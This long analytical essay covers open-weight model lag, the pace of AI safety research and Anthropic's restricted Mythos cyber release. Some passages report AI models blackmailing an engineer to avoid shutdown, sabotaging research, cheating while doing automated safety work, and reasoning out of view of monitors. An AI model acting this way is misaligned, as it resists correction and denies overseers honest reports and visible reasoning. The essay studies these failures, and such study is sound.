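The usual method is to find when a closed model (one whose weights are private) first reached the score of the best open-weight model. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) does this for 3 December 2026, using an index that combines many tests. The best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, scored 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier, and the newer Claude Fable 5.2 scored 368.

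The lag was only 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November. It then grew by a day every day, because nobody released a better open-weight model. An average over time is therefore longer than a lag measured on release day. If each new open-weight model starts r months behind the frontier and the next one arrives g months later, the average lag is

r + g/2

With r at 2 and g at 4, for example, it is four months.

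This method measures how long open-weight models took to reach an older level of capability, not how long they will take to reach today's. If the newest closed models contain an advance that is unusually hard to copy, researchers will see its effect on the lag only months later.

### Public and private tests

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines scores on many benchmarks. Using this index, Epoch AI found in October 2025 that open-weight models had trailed the frontier by about three months on average since January 2023, with an uncertainty range of roughly one to five months. At times there was no gap. In 2024, for example, Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 405B matched the best closed model until OpenAI released o1-mini.

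In May 2026, Epoch AI found that the lag had averaged four months since January. This is weak evidence that the lag had grown, because Epoch had changed its method from averaging over levels of performance to averaging over days. The newer figure also depends on a lenient rule for when an open-weight model has caught up. Epoch recalculated the index many times from random resamples of the benchmark scores, and counted an open-weight model as having caught up if it beat the closed model in at least 5% of the recalculations. The lag would have been six months if Epoch had required the open-weight model to have the higher estimated score.

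The choice of benchmarks makes a bigger difference. Another analysis from 2026 measured how long open-weight models took to pass a given score on each of 17 benchmarks after a closed model first passed it. The lag was four to six months on public benchmarks, whose questions anyone can read, but eight to ten months on private ones.

Developers can train on public questions, deliberately or by accident, or adjust a model until it does well on them. Epoch AI notes some evidence that open-weight developers do this more aggressively. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) may have seen the effect in GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), GLM-5.2 scored 75% on a public test of fixing software, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 81%. On CAISI's own unpublished test, which asks a model to rewrite programs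 in another programming language, GLM-5.2 scored 42% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. But the tests measure different skills, so practice on the public one may not fully explain why the gap is wider on the unpublished one.

Private tests can also overstate the lag. Testers who want to keep their questions secret often run open-weight models through outside hosting companies, whose versions may work slightly worse than the original. OpenAI had access to one of the supposedly private tests, which could have raised its models' scores. Private results are probably still the better guide to ordinary work, which has no published list of questions to practise on.

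### Short tasks and long ones

The estimated lag of a single model can vary from two months to nearly seven, depending on who tests it and on what. The table compares GLM-5.2 with closed models that performed about as well.

| Tester and tasks | Closed model at a similar level | How much earlier it came out |
|---|---|---|
| Z.ai, coding | Between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 | 2 months or less |
| UK AISI, 70 short cyber tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
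| CAISI, cyber tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| CAISI, all subjects | GPT-5.2 | 6 months |
| UK AISI, long simulated attacks | Claude Opus 4.5 | just under 7 months |

UK AISI's short tasks test particular hacking skills, such as breaking into a website. Its long tasks require the model to plan and carry out a complete attack. One of these, "The Last Ones", has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. UK AISI treats the long tasks as weaker evidence because it has fewer of them. It also cannot tell whether a model that gets stuck lacks a hacking skill or cannot keep to a long plan.

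Its overall estimate is a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. In October 2026, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* estimated a lag of six to seven months for the newer GLM-5.3. This does not necessarily mean that the lag grew again, because Epoch AI built its cyber index from about fifteen benchmarks that mostly measure how well a model writes exploits. According to 4o4 AI's summary, a study that rated cyber tasks by how long they take human experts estimated that the earlier GLM-5 was 5.7 months behind.

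### The joint assessment of Kimi K3

The British and American institutes tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 together in July 2026, shortly before the company was due to publish the weights. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes two tests.

In one test, models tried to exploit 41 known flaws in the software that runs web programs inside Google's Chrome browser. Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. The leading US models averaged 76%, according to The Decoder. The most serious kind of exploit lets an attacker run any code on the target machine. The leading US models achieved this for 20 of the 41 flaws on average, and Kimi K3 for none.

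In the other test, The Last Ones, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 reached step 11 and the best US models reached step 28.5. But Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, so it can sometimes take over a small, poorly defended network by itself if someone directs it to and gives it a way in. Its safeguards did not stop it from trying in either test.

The two institutes called these results preliminary and did not convert them into a lag in months. Their overall cyber rating for Kimi K3 is based only on the exploit test. They also switched off the US models' external safeguards, which are on in the public versions.

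An open model only a few months behind the frontier can still score much lower than the leaders if the frontier has just jumped. In April 2026, GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview brought some of the largest gains in hacking ability that UK AISI had measured. UK AISI warns that its estimate of a four-to-seven-month lag does not predict how soon open-weight models will match those gains.

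### Is the lag shrinking?

*Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) divides the history of language models into three eras. Developers first made models larger, then trained them to reason at length, and then trained them to carry out long tasks as agents. In each era, one company moved ahead and others copied it. The time open-weight models took to match the era's first closed model halved from each era to the next. This trend is based on only three points, each measured with a different set of benchmarks.

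However, in the analysis of 17 benchmarks, the lag was shortest around January 2025, when DeepSeek released its R1 model, and has grown since. Business Standard's *Open models match closed AI, but deployment remains real hurdle* reports that in Mozilla's comparison of average test scores, closed models led by 8 percentage points in January 2024, by almost nothing in February 2025 and by 3.3 points in mid-2026.

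Extrapolating these trends has not worked well. In *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026*, Dborin (2026) fitted a line to the lags on one popular index and found that it reached zero on that date. Dborin doubted the result because the average lag across 18 benchmarks had stayed at just under five months. On that date, Raschka measured a lag of 93 days on a related index.

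Mozilla's figures for the length of tasks that models can complete imply an even stranger forecast. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports that open-weight models trail by 4.4 months on this measure. Task length doubles every 3.9 months for open-weight models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. A lag of 4.4 months is 0.8 of a closed-model doubling, and open-weight models gain about 0.075 of a doubling each month, so they would take the lead in about 11 months. This is hard to believe because open-weight developers catch up partly by copying.

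### Frontier performance at home

A model can be free to download and still be too big for most people to run. In August 2025, Epoch AI estimated that models small enough to fit on a consumer graphics card match frontier performance within a year (*Open-weight models*).

That estimate is now more than a year old, and the best open-weight models have become very large. The weights of Kimi K3 take up about 1.56 terabytes. Tom's Hardware reports that running it requires at least eight of Nvidia's GB300 data-centre chips, and that Mozilla recommends 64 or more. In Mozilla's comparison, the best open-weight model that fits on one server scored 10 points below the top score, and the best that fits on one chip scored 23 points below. The lag is therefore longer than four months for people with a single chip.

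An unregulated developer can rent the hardware to run an open model, or pay a hosting company to run it. In either case, the provider can notice a suspicious customer and refuse service, which is no longer possible once the model runs on a home computer. If a frontier model reached a dangerous capability in January, the measured lags suggest that people could first rent an open model with that capability from an unrestricted host sometime between April and November, and might run one at home by the following January.

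### Why followers stay close

Open-weight developers do a good deal of their own research and can also use methods that others have published. Many probably use distillation too. Outsiders cannot easily tell how much each of these contributes.

Moonshot released Kimi K2.5 less than six months after OpenAI released GPT-5. Kimi K2.5 scored 148 on Epoch AI's index and GPT-5 scored 150, a difference within the margin of error. Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.5 took about an eleventh as much compute to train as GPT-5, though its estimate for GPT-5 is speculative.

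Researchers at Graphistry, a security company, suggested that GLM-5.2 might be an "illegal distillation" of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). Z.ai did not respond to Axios, and nobody has shown that the suggestion is true. In an announcement quoted in noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026), Z.ai attributes every improvement in its next model to post-training, in which a developer further trains an existing base model on tasks and examples. The improvements could have come from Z.ai's own research, but developers also commonly use distillation during post-training.

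The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain why Kimi K3 is weak at writing exploits. This could be because the public versions of US models have safeguards against such work, which would leave a student model few examples to learn from. Distillation would then spread the most dangerous abilities less than those that companies let everyone use. That would be good for the adaptation buffer, but there is little evidence for it so far.

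Keeping methods secret seems to delay competitors for only a limited time. OpenAI released o1-preview, its first reasoning model, in September 2024 without publishing how it had trained it. DeepSeek-R1 reached the same level 130 days later, and DeepSeek then published its own method.

### If companies stopped sharing

Leading companies could keep their best models for internal use or for a few trusted customers. Followers could then no longer distil those models, but they could still do research, hire people who know the methods and learn from public information. The true lag would probably grow, but nobody has measured by how much.

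The measured lag might even shrink, because it normally starts on the day a closed model becomes public. If a company uses a model internally for three months before releasing it, and an open-weight model matches it four months after the release, the measured lag is four months, but the capability has existed for seven. Epoch AI cites unreleased models as one reason its estimates may be too low. The extra months help society prepare only if the company shares the model, or what it learned from it, with people who can act on the information.

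Open-weight developers could also stop publishing, and some already withhold their best models. Meta, whose Llama 3.1 once matched the frontier, kept the weights of its Muse Spark model private in April 2026, and Alibaba has done the same with some of its Qwen models. The lag stayed short because Moonshot, Z.ai and DeepSeek went on publishing.

How far open models lag behind the frontier depends on the decisions of a few companies, most of them Chinese. The best American open-weight model on 3 December 2026 was Amazon's Ergo, which Raschka placed 177 days behind the frontier. Without the Chinese models, the lag that day would have been almost three months longer. The difference might be greater in the long run, because American developers would also be unable to learn from Chinese models.

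If everyone stopped publishing, the lag would grow by a day every day. Existing weights would still be available, and people could keep improving them, as Z.ai did when it built GLM-5.3 on the base model of GLM-5.2. To improve much beyond those weights, an unregulated developer would eventually have to train a new base model, and its deadline would again depend on the falling cost of training.

### Catching up, leading and doing harm

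Developers behind the frontier progress quickly partly because they have a leader to follow, so a developer four months behind could not necessarily lead the frontier four months from now. The AI Futures Project, for example, expects that if the leader stopped, a rival would need longer than the current gap to catch up.

The formula T_D = T_F + L applies only if a leading company reaches the dangerous capability first. If the leaders stopped short of it, adding four months to the date when they would otherwise have reached it could put the deadline much too early.

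Estimates of the lag also compare models' test scores rather than the damage they could do. UK AISI's simulated networks, for example, have no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. People who want to cause harm also don't have to wait for open weights, because they can use closed models. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) cites a *New York Times* report that Boko Haram militants in Nigeria plan attacks with AI, using mostly closed models.

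Open-weight models can also help defenders. Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, used GLM-5.2 to help protect itself during a security breach, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*.

A model can be dangerous while it is still behind the frontier. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, which was six to seven months behind the best closed models on cyber tasks, could turn published security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users received the update. It did this for six releases of the browser, at about $1,000 each.

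## Evidence on the speed of safety research

Safety progress has no agreed unit, so an estimate of T_S can't rest on evidence that anyone can check, as an estimate of T_D rests on prices, training runs and release dates. Gan had to assume that a month of safety research removes 8.3% of later danger.

### Substitutes for a measure

Effort is the easiest thing to count. In November 2026, Anthropic moved more than 100 additional employees to alignment, security and similar projects, according to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. But twice as many people may not make twice as much progress. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* also points out that Anthropic itself decides which work counts as safety work.

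A typical safety test puts a model in an invented situation and counts how often it lies, sabotages something or breaks a rule. Researchers can repeat the test on each new model. If a model never fails in n independent trials, they can conclude with 95% confidence only that its failure rate is below about 3/n. After 1,000 trials without a failure, the model could still fail up to about 3,000 times in a million uses, and it could fail more often if real situations differ from the test.

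Outside experts can also audit a company's claims. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, examined part of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report with access to private data. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed an early-warning threshold for automated research. An audit like this can correct a company's judgement of its present risk, but it does not measure how fast safety research is advancing.

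It can be hard to tell whether a field is making progress, as in interpretability, the study of how a model works internally. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* describes a breakthrough in 2023, when researchers learned to match combinations of neurons (the network's processing units) to concepts. By 2024 and 2025 the methods were failing on real language models, and different teams were getting different maps of the same AI.

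In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the company Goodfire reported preliminary results from one language model. He estimated that about 90% of its neurons' positive and negative signals, counted separately, had one main function. Some people at OpenAI called this a historic advance, while several specialists thought it was merely good work. In *I Can See Everything*, Zvi Mowshowitz warned that the 90% cannot be compared with an earlier figure of 1.7% to measure the field's progress.

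### Years that more researchers cannot replace

Nate Soares of MIRI argued that some safety research takes a long time however many people work on it. Soares (2022), in *A note about differential technological development*, illustrated this with a toy model in which alignment takes 1,000 person-years of work:

- 900 of them come in pieces that take five years each, and different people can work on the pieces at the same time.
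- The other 100 come in four pieces, each of which takes 25 years from start to finish.

Twenty researchers would need 50 years to do all this work. Forty could do it in 25 years if four of them spent the whole time on the long pieces. Adding another thousand researchers would not shorten this further, because the long pieces would still take 25 years.

Suppose AGI is 26 years away. A project that brings it two years closer leaves too little time for the long pieces, even if it also completes all 900 years of the other work. Soares used this example to reject a common defence of capability research, that it advances alignment more than it advances AI. In his view, people who say this are usually speeding up work that was never the bottleneck.

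Soares thought that observing how existing models behave is easy to divide among many people, but finding the right concepts for thinking about minds is not. He compared finding those concepts to Einstein's work on general relativity, which he doubted anyone could have produced without years of concentrated thought. He also thought that fields tend to build on slightly wrong ideas until a new generation, trained in those ideas but not attached to them, comes up with replacements. If alignment needs three such rounds, 25 years would be an optimistic estimate.

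Commenters on the post pointed out that all his examples come from mathematics and theory, and that engineering can go much faster with more people, as it does in wartime. The answer was that alignment is not yet an engineering problem, because nobody knows what a solution would involve. Others thought that rough practical methods might be enough to align AI at about the human level, and that those AIs could then help align slightly stronger ones, and so on. One commenter called this "alignment escape velocity". It works only if each round of safety research finishes before somebody builds the next AI.

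On this second view, stronger models make safety research faster, both because they are more realistic subjects to study and because they can do some of the work. They might shorten the work that Soares thought nobody could hurry. An AI that thinks ten times as fast as a person could, in principle, do 25 years of uninterrupted thinking in two and a half years. But it would have to be good at inventing concepts, and an AI with that ability might already be dangerous.

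Large numbers of AI workers would not remove the limits on the speed of safety research. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* argues that research is limited by whichever is scarcer, workers or the means to divide, coordinate and combine their work. Teams of AI agents are improving those means. The same constraint slows capability research, so it favours safety only if capability research is harder to divide than safety research.

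### Training that carries over and training that does not

In 2025 Anthropic reported that models from several companies sometimes behaved very badly in fictional dilemmas. Some blackmailed an engineer who was about to shut them down. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) compared ways to stop this in *Teaching Claude Why*. They worked mainly with Claude Sonnet 4, whose basic training ended before the dilemmas became public and so could not have included reports of them.

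The table shows how often the model misbehaved after each kind of extra training, averaged over tests of blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime.

| Extra training | Amount | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Examples of an AI behaving well in similar dilemmas | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar examples in which the AI also reasons about its values | about 30 million tokens | 3% |
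| More examples with reasoning | 85 million tokens | 1% |
| Examples of an AI advising a person who faces a dilemma | 3 million tokens | about 1% |

The advice examples are the most interesting because they differ so much from the test. In the examples, a user faces a dilemma and the AI only gives advice, whereas in the test the AI faces the dilemma and can act on its own. The training still carried over, and the model trained on these examples also did best on a broader automated audit. The quality of the advice was crucial, because the misbehaviour rate was 19% when the answers had not first been rewritten by Claude to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how it should behave.

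In a separate experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. In tests on a smaller model, the benefits of the constitution documents lasted through later reinforcement learning.

Training models directly on dilemmas like those in the blackmail test improved their scores but not their results in broader audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic trained this way, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but it misbehaved far more often in unfamiliar situations than Claude Opus 4.5, which had the newer training. Blackmail rates alone would have made the problem look nearly solved in both models.

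Anthropic had studied the problem in Claude Opus 4. Claude Opus 4.5, released about six months later, did not misbehave at all on the dilemmas. Six months is therefore a rough estimate of how long one company took to fix one known failure. Kutasov and colleagues do not expect their methods to stop a model from learning to cheat when its training rewards cheating, and they have no systematic evidence on whether the methods will work for much stronger models. They describe aligning superintelligent AI as an unsolved problem.

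Seven months later, Anthropic's interpretability team sounded less encouraged. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is consistent with Kutasov and colleagues, who found some training that generalized and some that did not. Lindsey's update suggests that training that generalizes is still the exception, and that researchers cannot yet reliably predict when it will.

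The team used to aim to fully explain how neural networks work. It now concentrates on research that should help immediately or within 6 to 18 months, partly because safety methods can become less effective. People can often catch a model misbehaving by reading its written reasoning, but newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at this than earlier Claude models, and that OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. When a method stops working well, researchers have to replace it, which moves T_S further away.

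Google DeepMind's interpretability team made a similar change in 2025. According to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the team gave up trying to reverse-engineer models completely and now tries to solve immediate problems and measure the results. In the discussion of the paper, one critic objected that important discoveries usually come from open-ended curiosity, and that Newton could not have planned his work around its future uses.

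A team that expects dangerous AI within two years has good reason to drop a ten-year project. But if Soares is right, T_S depends on the ten-year projects, and a near deadline will drive researchers away from them.

### AI systems as safety researchers

The clearest evidence that AI can speed up safety research comes from Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* (updated August 2026). Claude worked on ten kinds of failure, one at a time, including deception, privacy violations and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). It searched the literature, proposed a training method, trained a model with it, tested the result and tried again.

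Anthropic scored each method by how much of the "safety gap" it closed, which is the difference between the model's original score and a perfect one. A method that raises a score from 60% to 90% closes three quarters of the gap. Claude closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. The best methods also worked on tests that Claude had not seen during the research and on models up to 4.7 times larger.

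In tests on deception in a small Google model, Claude closed 85% of the gap on average, while methods from six experienced safety researchers closed 20%. Anthropic acknowledges that the comparison is unfair to the human researchers. Claude made more than 150 attempts in one run and saw the result of each, but the researchers had at most eight hours and could not revise their proposals after a test.

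In a more realistic trial, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on a stronger model, an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of its alignment training. Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 methods in 60 hours and closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the version of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic released. Sonnet 5's best method used just over 2,000 training examples, while Anthropic's usual procedure uses about 15,000 times as many.

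This is very fast, but Claude was working on problems that people had already identified and knew how to score. It also relied heavily on their published work. On sycophancy, 98% of its proposals were versions of one existing technique. Nobody has shown that it can notice an unknown kind of failure or devise a good test for one. *Alignment sofort automatisiert*, a German report on the work, similarly notes that ten benchmarks do not cover all of alignment. Anthropic did not check whether the improvements survive extensive later training on other tasks.

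Another difficulty is that the agents' work has to be monitored. A second AI checked about 1,600 records of it and found attempts to cheat in 39 of them, or 2.4%. Anthropic thinks it caught most of the cheating, because Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal such plans in its written reasoning. If later models stop doing this, people will have to spend more time checking the models' safety research, and some of the gain in speed will disappear.

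Soares said in 2022 that work close to the behaviour of existing systems is easy to do in parallel, and Claude did this kind of work in the trial. The result therefore fits his argument and the optimistic view equally well. A test that could distinguish between the two views would be whether AI can make progress on the conceptual questions that he thought take decades.

### When capability research speeds up too

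Safety research can speed up and still fall behind. From August to October 2026, METR studied how quickly Anthropic was improving its models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that the models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. An index of benchmark scores gave 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

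METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the current acceleration. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's best guess that about 80% of the acceleration comes from using AI in research, though METR considers that number very uncertain. The index may exaggerate the improvement because it favours tasks that are easy to check, and progress may have been unusually slow in the earlier period. The public cannot verify much of the argument because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers.

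Few people had expected so large an effect. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi Mowshowitz notes that METR's team had not expected it, and that the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

Anthropic's staff thought the effect was much larger. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* reports that, in informal polls, staff with access to the best internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. METR treats such answers as very weak evidence. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic survey and criticised its small sample, its coarse questions and the way it framed them.

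Both figures could be roughly right. Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher giving his own opinion, has argued that a large speed-up in coding can produce a much smaller speed-up in research. Suppose AI makes half of the work 12 times as fast and leaves the other half unchanged. The whole job then takes 0.5 + 0.5/12 of the original time, so it is only 1.85 times as fast.

METR's estimate covers only capabilities, so it does not show whether safety research has also doubled its pace. Suppose, hypothetically, that at the old pace the frontier would reach a dangerous level in 36 months and safety research would finish in 30. If capability research doubles its pace, the frontier reaches that level in 18 months, and safety research must move at least 1.67 times as fast to finish in time.

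Suppose AI cannot speed up 12 of the 30 months of work. The other 18 months of work must then fit into six, so AI has to make that part three times as fast. If AI cannot speed up 20 of the 30 months, safety research finishes late no matter how fast the rest becomes.

Some safety work probably speeds up as much as capability work. Training a model to be less deceptive uses much of the same code and equipment as training it to write better programs, and the tests give quick results. Companies can also choose to favour safety research. Anthropic now lets its safety researchers use a new frontier model immediately, but waits 14 days before using it for capability research. How much this short head start helps depends on how much of the work AI can do.

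Other safety work probably speeds up less. AI has improved fastest where a computer can check the answer, and nobody can write an automatic check for a danger that nobody has thought of. Safety researchers also often need to know why a method works before they can trust it on a stronger model, while capability researchers can keep a method simply because it works. Safety research at Anthropic is very likely faster overall than it was a year ago, but whether it is gaining on capability research is unknown. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that Anthropic's Dario Amodei called in September 2026 for slower progress so that safety could catch up, which suggests that he does not expect it to catch up at the present pace.

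### Can anyone put a date on T_S?

Surveys of AI researchers don't provide a date. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Katja Grace and colleagues, reports a late-2023 survey of 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences. About 70% thought society should prioritize AI safety research more. Of those asked about the alignment problem, 57% thought it was harder than other problems in AI, though most did not think it was more valuable to work on at the time. The survey is three years old, and most respondents were not safety specialists.

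Companies have set dates for particular goals. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) describes a goal from February 2026. The company wanted an internal method that could find as many ways round its safeguards against chemical and biological weapons as the hundreds of outsiders in its bug bounty, which pays people for finding flaws. The target date was 1 January 2027, and Anthropic announced on 6 October that it had reached the goal, 12 weeks early. It could set a date because it had a technical plan and a clear comparison for judging the result.

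Broader goals have been much harder to schedule. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Amodei wrote in 2025 that he wanted interpretability to reliably detect most problems in models by 2027, and that something like a full brain scan for AI might take five to ten years. By December 2026 his company's interpretability team had tools that helped to monitor its models, but did not consider them reliable enough to be the main defence. OpenAI hopes to have an AI researcher by March 2028 that can advance both capabilities and alignment. Even if it succeeds, the AI researcher would help with alignment but might not solve it by then, and it would speed up capability research as well.

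A reasonable estimate of T_S for a known failure with a good test is therefore a matter of months. For the control of superintelligent AI, any estimate is a guess. Soares's toy model would put it at 25 years or more, while someone who expects AI to do most of the research might say two or three years. The experiments so far do not show which is closer.

People would also have to agree on what counts as finished safety research, if it can be finished at all. In a passage quoted in the discussion of Soares's post, Yudkowsky said he would accept an AGI that could carry out one decisive task with less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. MIRI's draft treaty would require far more, including agreement among experts. Each company now decides for itself when a model is safe enough to train or release. An AI could easily pass one of these tests and fail another, so people who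 agreed on every fact about it might still disagree about whether T_S had passed.

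## A test case: the restricted release of Claude Mythos in 2026

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too dangerous to release publicly because of its skill at hacking. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, the company gave the model to selected organisations that maintain important software, so that they could fix flaws before attackers had a comparable tool. The programme was a deliberate attempt to use an adaptation buffer. Eight months later, there is enough evidence to estimate how long the buffer lasted and what defenders did with it.

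### The plan

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names eleven partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations got access. Anthropic offered up to $100 million of free use of the model and gave $4 million to groups that support open-source software, which anyone can read and volunteers often maintain. The model had already found thousands of serious flaws. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Another was in a line of code in video software that automated tests had run five million times.

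SC Media reports that Anthropic expected many other companies to have similar models within six to twelve months. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) thought the restriction was necessary, as he wrote in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing*. Others suspected a commercial motive. The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles* cites a *Financial Times* report that Anthropic was holding the model back until it had enough computing capacity to serve more customers. Both explanations could be true, and under either one the restriction gave defenders more time.

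### How long the lead lasted

The first rival caught up in about three months. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 scored higher than Mythos Preview on a test of writing exploits for known browser flaws, according to SC Media. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol also beat Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic had released in June, in UK AISI's simulated attack on a company network. But OpenAI reserved its strongest security features for approved users, so attackers did not automatically gain the same capabilities.

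In June, Anthropic also released Claude Fable 5, a public model of the same class with strict limits on hacking. On 12 June the US Commerce Department imposed export controls on both models. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that Anthropic needed a licence before giving access to any foreign person, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic responded by switching off both models for all customers, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. The government later let some trusted US organisations use Mythos 5 again, and withdrew the controls on 30 June.

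For up to 18 days, the order therefore kept a security tool from defenders as well as attackers. It did not affect foreign or open-weight models. The Japanese company Sakana AI advertised its system as having no risk of export controls.

Open-weight models were four to seven months behind on cyber tasks by July. In one test by the security company Semgrep, GLM-5.2 was slightly better than Claude Opus 4.6 at finding a common kind of website flaw, and cost about 17 cents per flaw. But Semgrep's co-founder told SC Media that no open-weight model was close to Mythos at writing exploits. In UK AISI's simulated attack in July, Kimi K3 got one step further on average than Opus 4.6 had, but fell five steps short of the first version of Mythos Preview that the institute had tested.

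Mythos therefore led other closed models only briefly, but it stayed ahead of models that anyone could download at least through the summer, and that lead matters more for the adaptation buffer. In October Anthropic moved the Glasswing members into a larger programme with three levels of access, which also covers its newer models.

### Finding flaws and exploiting them

An attacker has to find a flaw and then write a working exploit. Mythos Preview was clearly ahead at writing exploits. Epoch AI estimated in June that it was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% range of 3 to 13 months, while GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Some early comparisons found the two models roughly equal, but those comparisons used an early version of Mythos Preview or tests on which both models scored near the maximum.

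UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the early version completed all 32 steps of the simulated attack on a company in three of ten attempts, which no model had done before. The version Anthropic gave its partners completed it in six of ten, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*. It also completed an attack on a simulated industrial control system in three of ten attempts. UK AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against a network with active defenders.

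The evidence for a lead in finding flaws is weaker. Stanislav Fort of the security company AISLE gave eight models the faulty piece of code from one of Anthropic's main examples. All eight recognised the flaw, including a small open-weight model that costs 11 cents per million tokens. The results for the OpenBSD flaw were much more mixed.

Fort's test left out a large part of the work, which is deciding where to look. Several of the models also could not tell when the code was safe. When Fort showed them the repaired version, three of the open-weight models still reported a flaw in every run. If one piece of code in 1,000 has a serious flaw, a model that catches every flaw but raises a false alarm on 10% of the sound code would produce about 100 false reports for every true one. Security experts checked 1,752 of the serious flaws that Mythos Preview had reported in open-source software and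 found that 90.6% were real.

Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in curl, a widely used and heavily checked program for transferring data, and raised four false alarms. Other AI tools had already examined the code, and curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that Mythos was better at finding problems than those tools.

Across 21 large organisations, the number of serious flaws published in May was 262% above the 2025 average. Epoch AI warns that the increase may be due more to money than to the model, since defenders had just received up to $100 million of free use to search for flaws. Older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same budget.

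Glasswing paid for a large search for software vulnerabilities and kept Mythos Preview away from attackers. The search might have worked nearly as well with models that were already public, so the case for withholding Mythos Preview depends mainly on its ability to write exploits.

### More flaws than anyone could fix

By 22 May the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws in their own software, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing: An initial update* (2026). Anthropic had also reported 530 serious flaws to open-source maintainers, who had fixed 75 (14%). Anthropic's public dashboard, as quoted by Openwall (2026), lists 1,596 reported flaws of all severities, of which 97 (6%) were fixed. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly.

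This is partly because many of the reports were recent. Software developers usually have 90 days to fix a flaw before the finder publishes it. Anthropic says a serious flaw takes two weeks to fix on average, but that figure probably covers only the flaws that maintainers had already fixed, which would make it too low. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) thought something was wrong with the data and criticised Anthropic for not releasing the details.

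Organisations with paid staff did better. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in a single version of Firefox. Business customers using Claude Opus 4.7, a weaker model that was already public, fixed more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks, mostly in their own code.

If maintainers can fix 60 flaws a month and a better model raises monthly reports from 50 to 500, fixes rise only from 50 to 60. A longer head start gives maintainers more months to work, but funding them might protect people more than building an even better tool for finding flaws. Anthropic concluded that checking and fixing flaws had replaced finding them as the main obstacle.

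### The PHP emergency

In October 2026, two flaws in PHP, the programming language behind about 70% of websites, tested how quickly people could install a fix once they had one. The flaws let attackers take control of some web servers without logging in.

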